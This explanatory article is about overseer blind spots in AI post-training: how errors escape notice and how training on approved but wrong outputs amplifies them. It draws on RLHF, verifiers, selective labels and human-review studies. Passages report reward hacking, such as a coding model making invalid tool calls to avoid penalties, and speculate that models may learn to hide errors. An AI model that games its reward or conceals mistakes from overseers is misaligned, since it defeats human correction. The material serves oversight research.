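# Overseer Blind Spots and the Errors Missing from Corrective Training Data

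## How AI models are corrected from noticed mistakes

Much of an AI language model's behaviour comes from correction. A developer first trains the model to predict text, much of it from the web, which gives it a good deal of knowledge but little ability to use it on request. In the next phase, post-training, an overseer judges the model's outputs, and the developer uses those judgements to train it further. The overseer can be a person, a model that predicts people's preferences, a test suite or another AI. Corrective data is training data that marks an output as wrong, or as worse than another, through a label, a ranking, a low reward or a rewritten answer.

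Correcting a model from its mistakes depends on an overseer noticing them. An uncaught error is one that no overseer flags before developers train on the output or release the model. Overseers miss some errors by chance, and more review catches more of these. A blind spot is a kind of error for which an overseer's detection rate, the share of such errors it flags when shown them, is zero or close to it, however many examples it reviews.

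### From a flaw to a changed model

A bug in binary search shows how a mistake can go unnoticed. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Programmers long computed the middle position by adding the two ends of the remaining range and halving the sum. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) explains why this is a bug. A standard Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. In a list of 1.5 billion elements, a search that moves into the upper half adds 750,000,000 to 1,499,999,999 and gets −2,044,967,297. Halving that gives a position that does not exist, and the program fails. The program works correctly on lists of fewer than about a billion elements, and on longer lists if the search moves into the lower half.

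Training corrects the faulty line in this program only if several things happen. First, a training task must lead the model to write the line. An overseer must then see enough of the output. A human reviewer may see the code itself, while a test suite checks only the results of running it on certain lists. Next, the overseer must notice the flaw, either because the reviewer thinks about the size of integers or because one of the test lists is long enough to cause an overflow. Somebody or something must then record the verdict as a rejection, a reward of zero or a repaired line (adding half the distance between the two ends to the lower one avoids the overflow). Finally, developers must train on that record, with enough effect that the model writes the safe line the next time.

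These probabilities multiply. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, only about a third of such errors are corrected (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If any step never succeeds, none of these errors are corrected, however much the other four steps improve.

Software testers use a similar chain of conditions. *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating faults in programs, describes the RIPR model, which gives four conditions for a test to detect a fault. The test must reach the faulty code, the fault must put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state must propagate to the output, and the test's check must report it. For example, almost any test of a binary search runs the line that adds two indices to find the middle, but hardly any makes that sum overflow, so a test suite can run every line of the program and still miss the fault.

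### Where corrective data comes from

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning. Human judgement is still used, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production teams that repeatedly update their preference data, prompts and reward models. Overseers who miss an error in one round may therefore catch it in the next, provided that the prompts or the overseers have changed in a relevant way.

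Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on written answers, raising the probability of each word in them. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers and trained on about 13,000 prompts, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A demonstration is corrective if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, even if the writer never saw the wrong answer. Developers can also sample many answers from a model and fine-tune it on those that pass some check. In both cases, the overseer exercises judgement by choosing the text. If a contractor copied a binary search with an unnoticed overflow bug from a respected textbook, the model would be trained to reproduce the bug.

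Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people to compare answers. For InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.), labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices. This training usually assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy (the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs) towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the reward model was the overseer. Because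 only differences in score matter, a comparison carries no information about an error that both answers share. If two binary searches contain the same overflow bug and one has tidier comments, comparing them provides information about the comments but not the bug.

When a program can check the answer, developers can use its verdict as the reward instead of relying on a model of preferences. Such a program is called a verifier. For the reasoning model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers checked final answers in mathematics and ran code against predefined test cases. They sampled 16 outputs per question and scored each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and 12 of the 16 programs pass, each pass scores about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73, and training makes the failing programs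 less likely. If all 16 contain the overflow but the test lists are too short to trigger it, all 16 pass, every score is zero, and the group yields no corrective data. Lambert reports that many developers drop such problems in advance, keeping only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This filter can't distinguish a task on which flawed programs always pass from one the model has mastered.

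A false acceptance, which many papers call a "false positive", is the approval of a wrong output. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that the same wrong program passes a fixed set of weak tests on every attempt, whereas studies of noisy rewards usually model the errors as independent random flips.

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, and adversarial training is training on the failures it finds. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to flag story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe, other workers labelled them, and the researchers retrained the classifier and attacked it again. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) automated the search at OpenAI.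 They trained an attacking model alongside the models it attacked, rewarding the attacker for each valid failure it caused and the defenders for resisting. OpenAI has used attackers from this line in training its production models since GPT-5.2. For the binary search, the equivalent is a tester who tries to break the program by giving it a list of two billion elements. These methods make failures more likely to arise in training, but they do not by themselves make anyone better at recognising them. Ziegler and colleagues assumed an oversight process that could detect a catastrophic output in any new example.

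### Four ways for an error to escape

An error may never come up in training. Ziegler and colleagues describe failures that ordinary training does not encounter as "uncorrected by default". They say training may miss a failure because conditions after release are different or because the failure is rare. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output once in a million answers. Reviewers who read 30,000 answers have about a 3% chance of seeing even one case, however skilled or careful they are. Across 200 million answers after release, users would see about 200.

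In other cases the failure does occur in training, but the overseer cannot see the evidence of it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early account of training from pairwise comparisons, gives the classic example. Human evaluators watched video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot's hand ended up between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. They could not have judged the distance from a flat image, however closely they looked. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Developers sometimes restrict the view on purpose. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness reward assessed only the final summary of each answer, to interfere less with the model's reasoning, while the harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well.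 The helpfulness reward therefore could not penalize a false step in the reasoning that did not show in the summary.

The binary search bug was in one short line that anyone could read, but people failed to recognise it. Jon Bentley proved his version correct and tested it before printing it in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, where the bug remained for two decades. Bloch wrote the same bug into Java's standard library, and it stayed there for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. By his account, lists of a billion elements were inconceivable in the 1980s, which partly explains why experts missed the bug. Unlike in the robot hand case, a better view would not have helped Bentley's readers, who needed to ask a question about integers that did not occur to them.

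Lastly, an overseer may recognise an error without the model being corrected. When the InstructGPT labelers evaluated outputs, they also ticked boxes for particular flaws, including hallucination (making things up) and harmful advice. The reward model's training objective used only the rankings of the answers, not these ticks. If a labeler noticed an invented fact in an answer but still ranked it the best of a poor set, the ranking would have trained the reward model to favour that answer. Flaws can also remain after the developer discovers them. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It also found that the model made up factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, though it was more accurate overall. Anthropic published both findings with the release. The released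 model still had these flaws, whether because Anthropic had tried and failed to train them away or because it had put other improvements first.

Different overseers can miss the same flaw for different reasons. If a reviewer reads the binary search and doesn't recognise the overflow, the remedy is to train or prompt the reviewer. A test suite that runs the same program only on short lists misses the overflow because short lists don't trigger it, so a very long list should be added.

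### An early statement of the problem

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described much of this when RLHF was the main way of fine-tuning language models and verifiers were not yet used for much of it. The survey sorted the difficulties into problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy, and called each one tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, or fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

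In their survey, Casper and colleagues classed evidence hidden from the evaluator as a tractable problem, since developers can in principle show people everything the policy observes. They also classed slips from haste or inattention as tractable, though they admitted that nobody can eliminate them entirely. They considered it a fundamental problem that some tasks are too hard for people to judge even with full information and plenty of time, and that a model's outputs may mislead the people who rate them. They described the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft.

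An example in the survey shows how comparisons can favour the worse action when evaluators overlook something. Evaluators always see that action A is worth 1. In 40% of cases they recognise that action B is worth 10, but in the other 60% they miss its value and put it at 0. Most comparisons then favour A, although B is worth more on average. The same applies to hidden harm. If an answer looks slightly better than its rival but has a serious flaw that evaluators spot only 40% of the time, they will prefer it in 60% of comparisons.

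An appendix to the survey revised the usual mathematical description of feedback. In the standard version, y = f(H, x, ε), a person H looks at an example x and returns feedback y, subject to random noise ε. Casper and colleagues proposed instead

x ~ s(π, H₁, c₁),  y = f(v(π, x), H₂, c₂).

The process s draws an example from the policy π, possibly with help from a person H₁ in context c₁. The function v turns that example into what an evaluator sees. The evaluator H₂, in context c₂, then gives feedback on that view through the function f. An error can be missed because s never draws an example that contains it, because v omits it from the view, or because the evaluator sees it without recognising it, which is a failure in f. The revised version has no separate noise term. Random misses tend to average out as reviews accumulate, but a flaw that v omits is absent from every review.

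## What training does to an error that nobody flags

Depending on the training method, an uncaught error may be missing from the training data or included and marked as approved. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct, 25% contain visible errors, and 15% contain hidden errors. The overseer catches 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones, and never flags a correct output.

### Silence and approval

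Suppose a reviewer rewrites every answer where they find an error, and developers fine-tune the model only on the rewritten answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer rewrites 225 with visible errors and 15 with hidden ones. The reviewer misses the other 135 hidden errors, so the training data contains no corrections for them.

Filtering affects the same errors differently. If developers fine-tune the model on every answer the overseer accepts, they keep 760 of the 1,000: 600 correct answers, 25 with visible errors and 135 with hidden ones. The filtered set is better than the original because only 21% of its answers contain errors, down from 40%. But the share with hidden errors rises from 15% to nearly 18%, and the model is trained on those answers as examples of good ones.

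In reinforcement learning, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 even if it is wrong. Hidden errors therefore get an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.76 for all outputs. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely, so at first it makes hidden errors more common.

Comparisons provide no information about a flaw that both answers share, as with the two binary searches. They can also favour an answer whose flaw is hard to spot, as in the example from Casper and colleagues. Here, an answer with a hidden error beats one with a visible error in 90% of pairs, assuming the overseer picks at random when it finds errors in both answers or in neither.

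Leaving outputs out of the training data can also change a model's behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the developers at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Probabilities must add up to one, so making penalised attempts less likely makes other outputs more likely, and these can include the discarded attempts. The developers fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

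### Which errors the corrective data contains

Let fᵢ be the frequency of error type i among the model's outputs and dᵢ its detection rate. The share of type i among caught errors is

P(i | caught) = fᵢdᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ.

In the example, hidden errors are 37.5% of all errors but only 6.25% of caught ones (15 out of 240). Anyone who studied the model's errors through the corrective data would conclude that nearly all of them were visible. If the developers knew the detection rates, they could correct for this by dividing each count by its rate. The 225 caught visible errors would imply a total of 250, and the 15 caught hidden errors a total of 150. This correction fails for a blind spot, where the detection rate is zero, because the count is then zero however common the error is.

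Collecting more data from the same overseer doesn't change these proportions. An overseer who reviewed 100,000 outputs instead of 1,000 would catch 1,500 hidden errors instead of 15, which is useful if somebody picks them out and studies them. But the overseer would also approve 13,500 others. A reward model trained on all these verdicts would learn that such answers are acceptable about 90% of the time. More data would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to the correct value of zero.

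Having several reviewers check each output can help or hurt, depending on how they combine their verdicts. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, with the same detection rates as before, and the majority decides. They catch 97% of visible errors, up from 90%, but only 3% of hidden ones, down from 10%. If a single objection is enough to reject an output, they catch 27% of hidden errors, but in any realistic setting they also raise more false alarms. Neither rule helps with a blind spot that all three share. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a paper on unreliable preference judgements, reports experiments in which structured errors in the labels did far more damage than random noise at the same rate.

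A larger sample narrows the confidence interval even when the sample is biased, so a large survey can look more certain than a smaller one while being less accurate. Survey statisticians call this the big data paradox. *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (Meng, 2018) analysed survey data on the 2016 US presidential election. Willingness to respond was slightly related to how people voted, which made a huge sample no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37% on average, and the smaller one, with 2,700, was off by 14%.

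### Missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes values to go missing. The central condition is that the data are missing at random, which roughly means that whether a value is missing may depend on what the analyst has observed, but not on the missing value itself. Likelihood and Bayesian methods also require that the parameters of the missing-data process be distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, complain that people have used the term inconsistently.

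Suppose reviewers check half of all short answers and a tenth of all long ones, choosing at random within each group. The missing verdicts are then "missing at random", because an analyst who knows the lengths can correct for the gaps by giving each checked long answer more weight. If reviewers instead report only the mistakes they notice, the data are "missing not at random", because whether a mistake is recorded depends on what kind of mistake it is.

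Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, study this problem in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI products. Few users click either, and dissatisfied users click more often. They cite one deployed system whose raw ratings put its quality at 34%, when the corrected figure was 83%. They then simulated ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the ground truth. Statistical models with only weak assumptions about who responds missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points, because the same counts of clicks could come from a good system whose few unhappy users are vocal or a worse system whose unhappy users are quieter. Adding rough figures for how often a thumbs-up arrives and how far thumbs-down outweigh them reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Outside knowledge about the feedback process can therefore improve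 an estimate, but it would not reveal a flaw that users never notice, since a deceived user may click the same button as a satisfied one.

An approved error looks like a correct answer in the records, whereas a missing rating leaves a gap. This resembles positive-unlabelled learning, where some members of a class carry a label and the others are mixed in with everything else. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* calls the probability that a true member x receives its label, e(x) = P(s = 1 | x, y = +1), its propensity score. If the class is "wrong outputs" and the label is a flag, the propensity score is the detection rate for wrong outputs with the features x.

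### Selective labels and verification bias

Sometimes a human decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of outcome Y among cases that the human decision D selected, rather than P(Y | X), the probability among all cases. The same happens when developers establish the ground truth only for outputs that an overseer has flagged. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writes of the general problem that the evaluation data come from the decision system one is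 trying to improve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would have held, which reveals outcomes that would otherwise stay unknown. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach with tools from causal inference, though it calls the assumptions needed to determine a model's exact error rate too strong. For AI oversight, the approach suggests employing overseers with different habits, but this doesn't help where all of them approve the same wrong outputs. The 2018 paper's remedy is riskier in that situation, because it learns directly from the experts' decisions wherever they are very confident and so copies any mistake they confidently share.

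*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart conditions from ECGs, notes that selective labels are closely related to verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. Verification bias arises when doctors give the confirmatory test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A clinic scans 500 people for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent detection rate of 91%.

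Begg and Greenes proposed scaling the results for biopsied patients up to the full size of each group. If 50 of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans have cancer, then about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans do. If 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans have it, then about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans do. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. This estimate is valid only if, among patients with the same scan result, having a biopsy is unrelated to having cancer, which is again the missing-at-random condition.

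Even the corrected detection rate depends on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because it had confirmed no missed cases. They calculated that a single missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%. Verification bias is also common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

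A developer who has experts examine flagged outputs and a few accepted ones is in much the same position as the clinic. The experts must also be able to see what the overseer missed, as a biopsy can because it does not rely on the scan. A second look by the same overseer would rely on the same judgement as the first.

### Repeated rounds of training

Training changes how common each error is, so the mix of errors shifts from round to round. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective. For a prompt x and an output y with reward R,

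π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(y | x) / β).

Training multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the rewards come from human preferences or from verifiers. The formula has no term for ground truth, so an output's correctness matters only through its effect on the reward.

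Returning to the example, let β be 1 and let a flagged output earn 0 and an accepted one 1. An error type then earns 1 − d on average: 0.1 for visible errors and 0.9 for hidden ones. Correct outputs earn 1. Each round multiplies every share by exp(reward) and rescales. (Five such rounds have the same effect as a single one with β = 0.2.)

| Rounds | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | All errors | Flagged outputs | Errors caught |
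|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 15% | 40% | 24% | 60% |
| 1 | 71.7% | 12.1% | 16.2% | 28.3% | 12.5% | 44% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.5% | 1.7% | 12% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 10% |

After five rounds of training, this model's true error rate has fallen by about two thirds, from 40% to 13.5%. But flagged outputs have fallen by 93%, so a developer who tracked only flags would greatly overestimate the improvement. The overseer's ability has not changed, but it now catches 12% of errors instead of 60% because the errors it was good at catching have nearly gone, and 97% of those that remain are hidden.

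If the overseer never catches hidden errors (d = 0), they receive the same reward as correct outputs, so training preserves the starting ratio of one hidden error to every four correct outputs. As visible errors disappear, hidden errors rise from 15% to about 20% of all outputs and stay there, while the overseer eventually flags almost nothing.

Hidden errors can also receive a higher reward than correct answers, for example when a false claim makes an answer more persuasive. If hidden errors receive a reward of 1.1, the share of correct outputs rises to 73% after three rounds and then declines, and hidden errors outnumber correct outputs after about 14 rounds. The overseer flags fewer and fewer errors throughout, even while the share of correct outputs is declining.

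### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that error types do not influence one another. Here, removing visible errors raises the share of hidden ones only because the shares must add up to 100%. In a real model, the same parameters produce both, so a model that learns to avoid obvious arithmetic slips may become more careful about subtle ones too, or it may learn to make its mistakes harder to see. Either effect could be larger than those in the table.

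The example also gives each type a fixed detection rate, but real overseers may learn, or grow careless as flags become rare. Using two types instead of one matters a good deal. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a simpler case in which a verifier accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. They define J as the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If J is positive, wrong answers die out and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

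The overseer in the example has an average J of 0.6. If all its errors had that J, the error rate after five rounds would be about 3%, but it is actually 13.5%. Hidden errors have a J of only 0.1, or zero if the overseer never catches them. A high average can therefore conceal a type of error that training does not reduce. Detection varies this much in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that repairing the tests for 18 of 250 tasks removed about half of the false acceptances.

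Rad and colleagues show that the multiplication used in the table describes training with the divergence penalty. Without the penalty, methods that score each output against its group, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, tend to concentrate probability on whichever kind of accepted answer was most common at the start. Under Rad and colleagues' equations, an undetected error with a 15% share would slowly become less common relative to a single correct solution with a 60% share. But if the correct answers were split among six solutions with 10% each, the error would be the most common accepted answer, and its share would grow relative to each of theirs as long as some other outputs were still failing.

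Finally, the example ignores the random drift in shares that occurs because real training samples a limited number of outputs. This drift matters most when a hidden error and a correct answer earn the same reward. The example also cannot produce new kinds of error, because it updates shares by multiplication and a share of zero stays at zero.

### When not intervening counts as approval

People who supervise a robot or a self-driving car often take control only when something goes wrong. Developers who train on records of this supervision must decide how to treat the periods without intervention. One method, HG-DAgger, ignores them and learns only from the actions people take after stepping in. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats them as approval. It labels the machine's actions "good enough" as long as the expert does not intervene, except for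 the last few before a takeover, which it labels bad. It also trains the machine to imitate what the expert did next.

The researchers compared the two methods on a model car learning to take a sharp right turn. Both learned to avoid collisions. The car that also learned from the expert's silence steered more smoothly, with a jerkiness of 0.0135 against 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver, but it needed more samples from the expert (311 against 223). Silence from an attentive expert is useful evidence. But when the researchers made a simulated expert very reluctant to step in, the car failed to learn. In another simulation, the expert scored similar-looking situations inconsistently, so the method labeled some bad situations as good and its performance plateaued.

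Later methods differ in how they handle the supervisor's mistakes. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) assumes that the expert always knows the best corrective action, which it lists as a limitation. *RLIF* (2023) uses the decision to intervene as a reward signal, and its experiments cover several intervention strategies because real experts don't always intervene at the right moment. *MILE* (2025) models why the expert did or did not intervene, instead of treating every period without intervention as approval.

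In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied language-model agents that asked needless questions about clear requests. They scored a change to the model by how much it reduced the overseer's burden, B = (W + 2I) / N, where N is the number of episodes, W the number watched and I the number of interventions. If the overseer watches 20 of 100 episodes and intervenes in 5, the burden is 0.3, no matter how many of the other 80 failed. Their simulated overseer had the right answer in every episode it watched, and they also reported failure counts from watching every episode, so their results do not depend on the unwatched ones having gone well. With a fallible overseer, the burden would also fall if the agent's errors became harder to notice.

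## Why human reviewers miss errors

People are still the main check on many AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. But how often a person detects a given kind of error depends on what they know, how much time they have, how common such errors are, how reliable the system has seemed so far, and what they choose to check.

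### Checks aimed at the wrong risk

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people supervising an AI coding agent. Each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. For each task, the agent wrote a function. The participant could read it, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent, but the function had to pass automatic checks before the participant could hand it in. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, contained a defect that made the checks fail on another, and contained a silent defect that passed the checks on the third. The researchers had planted the defects, so they knew which first attempts were wrong. They also warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

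One task was to add up a member's charges. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The table follows the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable data through the stages of a successful review.

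| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) | 28 (39.4%) |

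Participants relied on the compulsory checks alone in only six of the 43 failed tasks. In 23 others they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, and in five they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In none of these 34 tasks did the participant produce output that would have exposed the defect. In another five, the participant produced such output but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

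Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of defects resolved then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, although participants were no more likely to do extra checks. They improved most clearly at understanding revealing evidence when it was in front of them, which they did in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The increase in well-aimed checks was too small to rule out chance. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement, as one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap. The researchers could give this feedback only because they had planted the defects, whereas in ordinary review nobody can tell a reviewer about an error that everyone missed.

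Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of failure. They rated it at least 4 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they failed to resolve the silent defect, so a developer who sent only the uncertain verdicts for a second review would have missed most of these failures. The average rating fell only slightly after the feedback, from 4.17 to 4.09. Ratings of thoroughness were a better indicator, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved.

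The exercises were short, the defects were artificial, and at least one participant put in less effort because the stakes seemed low. But two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a mostly reliable model.

### Expertise and time

Participants with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects. Those who called themselves beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest. Success varied even more from one defect to another. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a program that merged overlapping class times. The code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also merged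 classes that ran back to back. Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

Supervising AI may also weaken the skills it requires. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply to AI agents an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

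The effect of time is harder to assess. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. The difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because understanding and repairing a defect itself takes time. But reviewers often have no extra time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce work faster than people can review it and repeated requests for approval turn review into a reflex. Saturation can go on for a long time before any particular failure gets through.

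A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Reviewers can get faster without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, people missed small but important errors. The researchers then tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

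### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target. When the share of displays containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) offers the less worrying explanation that people who rarely see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and sometimes answer "no" when they have seen it. Given a chance to correct their last response, they caught their mistakes.

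Hasty answers don't seem to be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in work where experts can take their time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied it in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

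The two settings differed in how common cancer was, but the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, since no patient depended on the result. Their explanation is that people who expect few cancers need stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. False alarms were also less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), which fits this explanation, although the difference could be due to chance.

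More recently, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Asking reviewers to flag anything doubtful would offset a raised threshold, though it would also produce more false alarms. It would do little for a reviewer whose mind is wandering.

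People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who regularly finds ordinary mistakes in a model's answers may still miss an unusual one.

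Successful training makes errors rarer, so if reviewers of AI output behave like the radiologists, their detection rates will fall as the model improves. The earlier example of repeated training kept detection rates fixed, so it may have been too optimistic about human overseers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. One possible remedy is to plant known errors among the outputs, which makes errors more common and shows whether reviewers are still catching them. However, developers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

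### Deference to a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

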